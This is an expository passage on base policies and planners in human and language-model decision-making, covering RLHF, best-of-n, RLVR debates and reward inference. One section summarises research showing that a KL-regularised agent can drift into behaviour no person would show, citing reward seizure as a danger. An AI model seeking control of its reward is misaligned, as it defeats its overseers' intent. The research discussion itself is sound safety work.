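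In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used this game to test whether experts look further ahead than beginners, which chess research had left unresolved. They fitted a model in which the player judges positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and keeps extending the most promising sequence of moves until deciding to stop. Estimated search depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among players of a mobile version. These estimates depend on the model because nobody can observe search depth directly, but the model also predicted response times and eye movements.

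*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents an experienced player with the average setting from those data, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. It contrasts this with a shallower kind of simulation, which better describes people who are new to a game. So besides replacing planning with habit, practice in games can improve the judgements that guide the search, and players then search more deeply.

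People also vary how far ahead they plan from one problem to another. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people puzzles in which they had to collect gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, which required planning up to eight gems ahead. People tended to plan about as far as each puzzle required.

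### Replay as rollout

Recordings from the hippocampus may show some of these simulations. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. While a rat rests, these cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path, a pattern researchers call replay. In an experiment described in *Recurrent Spiking Networks Solve Planning Tasks*, rats in a square arena found food alternately at a known home location and at one of 36 places chosen at random. The experimenters recorded about 250 hippocampal neurons at once. Before a rat set off for home, their activity often traced a route there from its current position.

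Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, modelled hippocampal replay as rollouts in a neural network that moves through a maze towards a goal. At each step, the network either moves or performs a rollout, which simulates a series of moves drawn from its own policy. A rollout takes time that the network could have spent moving, so it has to learn when simulating is worth the delay. The result of each rollout feeds back into the network's activity and can change its next move without changing the trained connections. The base policy therefore supplies the simulated actions and learns when to use the planner.

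People solving similar mazes paused longer in situations where the network was more likely to imagine moves. The network's imagined paths also resembled replays recorded in rats. These similarities make the model plausible, but they don't prove that replay causes better choices, because a brain could produce the same sequences while planning in some other way.

Replay also occurs when there is nothing to plan. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured brain activity in people before and after choices. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning was more useful, as the rollout theory predicts. After people learned the result, replay favoured paths they hadn't visited recently, which would help preserve fading memories but not with the choice they had just made.

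## Language models as base policies

Researchers can only infer a person's habits and plans from behaviour. Language models are easier to study in this respect, because developers can save a copy of a model before training it on rewards, then run both versions on the same problems.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the two-part model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the base policy π0 is the model after pre-training, when it has learned only to predict existing text. The planner then shifts the probabilities towards responses with higher reward. It can be a further stage of training or a procedure that runs each time someone uses the model.

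Adding a token to a text always produces the same new text, so transitions are deterministic. Conditioning on success and reweighting by reward therefore give the same policy, and the planner can't favour a choice because of a lucky transition. When the model talks with a person or uses a search engine, luck does affect the outcome, because the model doesn't write all of the text.

The reward usually comes only at the end, so we can also treat a whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. Its base probability π0(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

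### Reward training as Bayesian inference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model on a reward that predicts which responses people prefer. It usually includes a penalty for KL divergence from the pre-trained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this kind of training approximates a Bayesian update. The pre-trained model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the posterior is the exponential solution derived earlier:

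π∗(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Raising the penalised objective moves the model closer to this posterior, as proved earlier. A neural network usually can't match the posterior exactly, so training finds a nearby distribution that the network can represent. This is variational inference, which Levine used to keep a planner from assuming that random events will go in its favour.

Without the penalty, the objective is highest when all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Suppose a user asks for a name for a café, and the base model is equally likely to suggest four names with rewards of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.20. A pure reward maximiser always suggests the first name, although the next two have almost the same reward. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the probabilities are 37%, 33%, 30% and 0.03%, so the model almost never suggests the bad name but still varies among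 the other three. Korbak and colleagues call the loss of variety without the penalty "distribution collapse". The collapsed policy is the correct solution to the unpenalised objective, so training for longer or exploring more thoroughly wouldn't prevent the collapse.

They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. One can object that collapse is harmless when a question has a single right answer, and that a designer who wants varied café names could reward variety directly. On this view, the penalty is mainly a safeguard against errors in the reward. The disagreement is partly about whether a language model should represent a distribution of texts or make the best decision.

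The Bayesian view also separates the target distribution from the method of reaching it. A program could draw a café name from the base model, keep it with probability exp((r − 0.90)/β), and otherwise draw again. The names it keeps follow the posterior exactly, without any training. In this example, the program needs about 1.5 draws on average for each name it keeps, but it can need millions when good responses are rare.

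### Recipes with and without the penalty

The first project to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β automatically, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence was below the target. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models that developers have since moved to a small fixed β, and that many dropped the penalty when training models to reason. The open-source training software open-instruct has a β of 0.05, but Lambert shows a healthy training run with the same software at β = 0.

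According to Lambert, recipes from 2026 for models that use tools are also dropping the penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. These are only a few examples, and companies that don't publish their recipes may do something different.

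Newer methods limit how far the policy in training drifts from the version that generated its data, instead of how far it moves from the pre-trained model. Lambert gives two reasons for this change. First, reasoning models often train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, and such a program is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. Second, in long tasks with tools, drift from the version that generated the data is the more urgent problem.

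The base policy still matters when β = 0, because the model starts training from it and learns from its own samples. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that such training tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty.

### Best-of-n as a planner

Best-of-n sampling improves responses without changing the model. The planner draws n responses from the base policy, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. The method needs only samples and a ranking, so it works even when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

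Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, rank all possible responses by score and let u be a response's position in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If every response is individually very unlikely and there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

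∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) E[log u]

The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives the formula. If some responses have substantial probability, several values of u correspond to the same response. Merging outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so in this case the formula is an upper bound.

The bound is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84 nats for n = 16 and only 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The density n uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap.

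In the mountain race, suppose the planner draws 16 routes by coin toss and uses a correct map to pick the best one. The winning ridge route is among them 99% of the time, since the chance of missing it is (3/4)¹⁶. The planner compares complete routes, so it doesn't undervalue the ridge the way one-step rollouts do. The divergence is 1.32 nats, which is below the bound because there are only four routes.

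If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the base policy solves a problem with probability p, best-of-n solves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This quantity is also called pass@k, with k in place of n. It measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct, so a model's pass@k is the success rate of a best-of-k planner with a perfect judge.

### New abilities or better odds

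Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only makes them more likely to produce answers they could already give.

Under exact reweighting, a reward of 1 for correct answers multiplies the odds of success on every problem by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, a success rate of 10% becomes 45%. No success rate would fall, so pass@k couldn't fall for any k. Even a rare correct answer could become common, as long as its base probability isn't zero. In practice, training can't reward an answer until the model produces it.

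Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, illustrates this limitation. For each problem, the current policy writes a group of responses, often eight. GRPO then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a group in which every response fails contributes no reward signal. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, every response fails in 99.2% of groups of eight.

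#### Many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR at large values of k. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

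Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. In support, they found that the trained model's responses were among those the base model was most likely to write, though they tested this on only two problems. A model trained on solutions from a stronger model did beat its base at every k, which suggests that imitating a teacher can add something that RLVR did not.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might seem likely to preserve variety. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's randomness didn't close the gap either.

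A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through wrong reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's responses to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain much of the result there. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

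Failing all k attempts doesn't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, even when k is large. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 23% chance of succeeding within 256. Pass@k measures whether a model can find a correct answer within k attempts, and a high score doesn't help a user who can't recognise the one correct answer among hundreds.

#### When the curves cross

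*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) argues that many published crossings could be noise. The points on a pass@k curve come from the same responses, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at one value of k and behind at a larger one. Of nine publicly available models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

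The token limit affects the comparison because base models often reach it before finishing a response. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one with 32,000. At the lower limit, 30.6% of the base model's responses were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's.

With the higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base between about 10 and 60 attempts. The evidence did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. Yang also trained a small model in four ways with GRPO and tested each version for up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems. All four versions fell behind the base near 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained on example solutions stayed ahead. Some models therefore do fall behind their base as attempts increase,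 but the effect is less general than the first results suggested.

The losses come from a small minority of problems. Yang describes two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Exact reweighting would have raised both success rates equally, so practical training does something else as well. Across the experiments, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve. This answer was often the base model's most common mistake. For most of these problems, even giving the trained model the start of a correct solution didn't help. Hard problems became easier on average, so pass@k can fall even when the model has improved on many problems.

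#### Sharpening without rewards

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to reproduce the gains without any training or reward. They sample whole responses in proportion to the base probability raised to a power:

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^α

This is the reweighting formula with log π0(y|x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Their setting of α = 4 gives β = 1/3. Using this reward assumes that responses with high probability under π0 are also good.

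Lowering the temperature separately for each token gives a different result from lowering it for whole responses. Suppose the first token can be A, which leads to one response with probability 0.4, or B, which leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. At α = 4, sampling each token at low temperature chooses A only 16% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much less than 0.6⁴. Sampling whole responses chooses A 61% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is more than twice 0.3⁴. The whole-response method is coherent because it accounts for the later choice being sharpened too.

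There are too many possible responses to list, so the method revises a draft. It picks a random position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based mainly on its probability under the base model. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
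|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sampling whole responses | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Much of the gain came from the low temperature alone, and sampling whole responses added a further gain. Sampling whole responses also gave a pass@k on MATH500 at least as high as the base model's. These results suggest that much of what GRPO achieves on such tasks was already available in the base model.

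The result doesn't seem to extend to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on AIME with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. The method also made the 4-billion-parameter model repeat itself more and reach an answer less often. A later paper, also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), improves the method by rewriting from points where the next token is most uncertain, so inefficient sampling may explain some of the failure.

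Sharpening by likelihood also favours a wrong response over a correct one if the base model does, and more computation can't fix this. If the base model gives a wrong response a probability of 50% and a correct one 10%, raising both to the fourth power makes the wrong response 625 times as likely as the correct one, instead of 5 times. This resembles the locked problems that Yang found, although GRPO rewards correctness rather than likelihood.

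#### A few decisive tokens

Zhang and colleagues also measured where the gain from RLVR occurs. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the success rate to 18.4% and so recovered 90.5% of the gain.

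Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's preferred token at the later points of disagreement, the success rate was only 14.7%. The trained model's decisions therefore contain information that the base model's preferences lack.

The mixed system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Keeping the base policy for most tokens seems to preserve variety, which a planner that revises only some states would also do. But the experiment doesn't show that the decisive choices were easy to find, because they came from a trained model and the system has to run both models at every step.

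#### Evidence for new abilities

Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual for the ProRL project. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. The ProRL model was one of the two small models that fell behind their base models on Yang's mathematics problems. Both results can be correct, because long training may add abilities in one area while reducing variety in another.

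In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give clearer evidence by controlling what the model learned beforehand. They trained a small network from scratch to apply rules that shorten strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The hard problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens, so the network had to find shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a".

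The pre-trained network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training it only to imitate its own successful responses worked less well, because those responses often contained invalid steps, which the network also copied. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in failures.

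A related experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, gave a similar result. The trained model found solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024. Shortcuts are unusually valuable in these tasks, so the results show that RLVR can build new procedures, but not how often it does so in ordinary mathematics.

This doesn't require the planner to choose actions with zero base probability. Each round of training changes the policy that produces the next round's samples, so a shortcut that was once extremely rare can become common and then form part of a longer one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR builds new solutions by improving smaller skills that the model already has. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in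 a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 12% of the time, so sharpening the individual steps can look like a new ability when only the whole problem is scored.

Other recent studies point in both directions:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested one training run of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, but pass@64 fell below the base model's. The paper calls this decisive, though one run can't settle the general question.
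- *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's outputs but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. Other internal representations might still change.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model couldn't solve became solvable during training. Restricting training to the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256, while training on easier ones could lower it.
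- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information. Its best result in 2 attempts beat the base model's best in 16, but the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more attempts than that to catch up.
- Cai and colleagues gave models a few worked solutions from a teacher before each of three rounds of GRPO. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied some of the new information, so this is partly imitation.

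The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' description of many ordinary training runs, but not their broader claim that the base model limits what RLVR can do. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

### Why staying near an imitator may not be enough

Designers often use a KL penalty because they trust the base policy to behave somewhat like the people whose text it learned from. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this reasoning can fail. They say in their abstract that all cutting-edge language models have such a penalty. That no longer fits the recipes Lambert describes, but the result still matters wherever developers rely on a KL penalty.

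The simplest problem is that KL divergence doesn't behave like ordinary distance. Suppose a trusted person never deletes a certain file, but an imitator with limited data deletes it with probability 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes deletes the file.

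#### The theorem

The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, ξ. Like AIXI's mixture, ξ gives more weight to shorter programs, but its hypotheses are about how the trusted person behaves.

Let U be the utility function that an agent maximises, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the best the agent could achieve. K(·) is Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length behind AIXI's weights. When E happens after history h, there is a policy with value above v whose total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

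d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))

The constant d covers the code for a search and doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. The last term is the length of the program needed to specify the product of the target value v and the imitator's probability for the history so far.

The proof pairs every hypothesis about the person with an altered version that makes the same predictions until E happens, then switches to a policy that achieves a value above v. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the altered version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before E can't change this ratio, because both versions predicted the same actions. The agent can therefore switch to the high-value policy at a total divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. It incurs most of this divergence early, because the imitator treats the agent's first unusual actions as evidence that the person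 behaves this way after E.

More data about the person doesn't solve the problem as long as simple unprecedented events can still occur. Such events become rarer with experience, but the complexity of the simplest one that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. If near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the reward itself, only a tight limit on the planner's total divergence from the base policy would rule that behaviour out.

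#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the base policy. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The reward measured how positive those replies sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the agent had a strict limit of either 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence from Mixtral.

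When its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent followed the same strategy less consistently. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, even though the same total limit allowed less divergence per token. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token could miss a change like this.

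GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original Mixtral better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent so persistently.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are usually simple, and the theorem's most worrying conclusion also depends on that. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the behaviour in the experiment was unhelpful silence, which is far from catastrophic.

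#### A more cautious imitator

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three hypotheses give the first probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and the second 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The minimums are 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves a 0.2 probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

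If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any upper limit on an agent's divergence from the imitator is then also an upper limit on its divergence from the person. If that divergence is finite, the agent can never do something the person would never do. With a suitable setting, the true description stays in the set with high probability, and requests for help become rare over time.

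Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They suggest that several models together might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all leave out the same possibility. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could prevent it from finding useful strategies that no person would try.

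### Planning in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If x is the question, z the reasoning and a the answer, the probability of the answer is

π(a|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) π(a|x,z)

The same policy writes both the reasoning and the answer, with no separate program to search or score. But the reasoning can act as a planner, for example by trying an approach, finding a contradiction and going back. Each token becomes part of the state, so later choices can depend on the results of earlier simulated ones. Jensen and colleagues' maze network also fed its own rollouts back into its decisions, but an observer could tell its simulated moves from its real ones, whereas written reasoning uses ordinary tokens for both.

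We can therefore divide the model into a base policy and a planner in two ways. If the base policy is the answer the model would give immediately, the written reasoning is the planner. If the base policy is the pre-trained model, it can already plan in writing to some extent, and reward training is the planner that improves this ability. Yue and colleagues found long solutions with signs of reflection among the base model's responses to hard problems, so the second description fits at least some of these models.

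Training can improve how a model plans as well as the answers it gives. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME tests, the trained model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. Inserting such words by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit, so the model must also have learned what to reconsider and how to continue. Training had the opposite effect on Abdulsalam and colleagues' string-shortening network, which learned to replace several written steps with one, turning explicit planning into something closer to habit.

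The reasoning steps a language model writes don't always determine its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures their influence by cutting the reasoning off at different points and checking how much the answer changes. It also tests whether another model can predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning is verifiable or that the answer depends on it. If removing the later steps leaves the answer unchanged, those steps weren't needed, and earlier text or the model's internal activations may have already determined the answer.

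## Identifying the parts in a given agent

An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour can't uniquely determine its base policy, reward and planner, however long they watch.

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1. Taking logarithms in the reweighting formula gives

log [ π(A)/π(B) ] = log [ π0(A)/π0(B) ] + [ R(A) − R(B) ] / β

The observer knows the left side, log 4 = 1.39, but nothing on the right. At β = 1, three quite different agents behave in this way:

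| Base policy (A to B) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.39 | 80% to 20% |
| 4:1 | 0 | 80% to 20% |
| 16:1 | −1.39 | 80% to 20% |

The last agent gets more reward from B but has a strong habit of choosing A. Observing more of the same choices only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise. The temperature is also unknown, and at β = 2 an agent with a uniform base policy needs a reward advantage of 2.77 to make the same choices.

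An experimenter can estimate β by changing the reward. If an extra reward of 1 for B lowers the share of A to 60%, the log odds have fallen by about 1, so β is about 1. This still doesn't show how much of the original log odds of 1.39 comes from the base policy and how much from reward. To find out, the experimenter needs a choice where the difference in reward is known. Outcome devaluation is meant to create such a choice by removing the value of the food. If neither option leads to anything the agent wants and it still chooses A 80% of the time, the preference comes from the base policy.

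Developers of a language model can measure its base policy directly because they have a saved copy of it. The exponential solution then gives the reward of each response as β log[π1(y|x)/π0(y|x)], up to a constant for each prompt. This is exact only if training reaches the exponential solution, which it usually doesn't.

Longer problems have more unknowns. Suppose a runner in the mountain race always takes the forest. The runner may enjoy forests, never consider the ridge, believe that both ridge turns end in the chasm, or plan with coin-toss rollouts. All four explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the course and the runner's information stay the same.

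### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result for an observer who knows the agent's policy and world model perfectly. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward.

They also describe specific decompositions that fit any deterministic policy. Here they are for a runner who always takes the ridge and the winning turn:

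| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns the observed policy for every reward | Zero everywhere |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the runner takes, 0 for the others |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the runner takes, 0 for the others |
| Sign-reversed | Minimises the return | −1 for winning |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the runner wants nothing, and in the greedy pair, the runner wants only to make these particular moves. Neither pair attributes any mistakes to the runner. The sign-reversed pair is the ordinary explanation, that the runner maximises the chance of winning, with the signs of both parts flipped. It describes someone who hates winning and always makes the worst possible choice.

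The difference matters for helping the runner, because an assistant that accepted the sign-reversed pair would try to make the runner lose. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

#### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

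Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Kolmogorov complexity, K(·), measures simplicity by program length. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can produce the policy by running one on the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So for every pair that fits the policy,

K(π) ≤ K(p,R) + c₁

A program for the policy also needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate pairs:

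K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Combining the two gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p,R) + c₁ + c₂

No explanation of the policy can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The constants depend on the programming language, and they are small in any language that can easily express steps such as looping over actions. The sign-reversed pair is about as complex as the original because the two differ only in their minus signs.

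Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time does not reliably exclude the greedy pair. That pair normally computes the observed policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward's program can recognise its special form and run the policy just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes these pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

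#### How strong the argument is

The inequalities show that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest explanation, but not that they are simpler than the reasonable explanation we want. If the reasonable explanation is 50 bits shorter than a degenerate pair, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit still favours it by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to conjecture that any reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the minimum. Their main reason is that a reasonable explanation has to say which parts of behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to specify the size of this bias in every case. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds.

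But an explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without being longer. A list of the first million square numbers doesn't state the rule that produced it, yet the shortest program that prints the list contains the rule. Likewise, if a brain computes actions from separate goals and plans, the shortest description of its behaviour might separate them. The evidence on habits suggests that brains at least don't divide the two cleanly, so the conjecture remains open. Even if it is true, choosing the shortest description wouldn't rule out the sign-reversed pair, because a program that maximises R and one that minimises −R are about equally short.

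One can also object that the argument would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but a "law" that simply listed every event would fit just as well. Armstrong replies in a follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, whereas a runner who wants to win and one who wants to lose may behave identically but need opposite kinds of help. This is a good answer when the aim is to help someone, but an observer who only wants to predict the runner on the same course can use any of the pairs.

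#### Assumptions that would suffice

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as approximately rational.

Two assumptions are enough in the race. The first is that the planner never lowers the expected return, whatever the reward. This excludes planners that ignore or minimise the reward, but the greedy pair can remain because its planner could be a perfect maximiser. The second is that the reward depends only on whether the runner wins. A runner who always wins must then either value winning or be indifferent to it. Both assumptions are doubtful for real people, who make systematic mistakes and care about how they reach a result as well as the result itself.

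One empirical approach learns the planner from tasks where the reward is known, then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. This works only if people plan the same way in both settings. Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Another method starts with a planner that makes random errors and adjusts it to fit the data. All of these approaches rely on an assumption about the planner that could be wrong.

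### When the form of the planner is known

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Even a correct and fully specified planner leaves some ambiguity, because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity remains for an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform base policy. They assume that the observer knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the temperature. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values v(s), the reward

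R(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

makes that policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s). The policy therefore reveals nothing about the values.

The same result follows from counting. The race has three forks with two actions each, so there are six unknown rewards. Observing the policy gives one independent probability per fork, which leaves three unknowns. Suppose the reward for climbing to the ridge rises by 0.2 and the reward for either turn there falls by 0.2. The runner's choices stay the same. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward in this way, for some function Φ of the state, is called potential shaping.

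#### Observing a second agent

A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose an agent can either stop and receive x or wait and receive y one step later, and the episode ends after either reward. At β = 1, the log odds of stopping are x − γy. An agent with γ = 0.9 that stops 52.5% of the time has log odds of 0.1, which fits x = 1 and y = 1, but also x = 0.1 and y = 0. If another agent with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 stops 62.2% of the time, its log odds are 0.5, and only x = y = 1 fits both agents.

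The general proof uses the same idea. Write a tilde for anything belonging to the second agent. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's removes the unknown reward:

β log [ π(a|s)/π̃(a|s) ] = γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′) − v(s) + ṽ(s)

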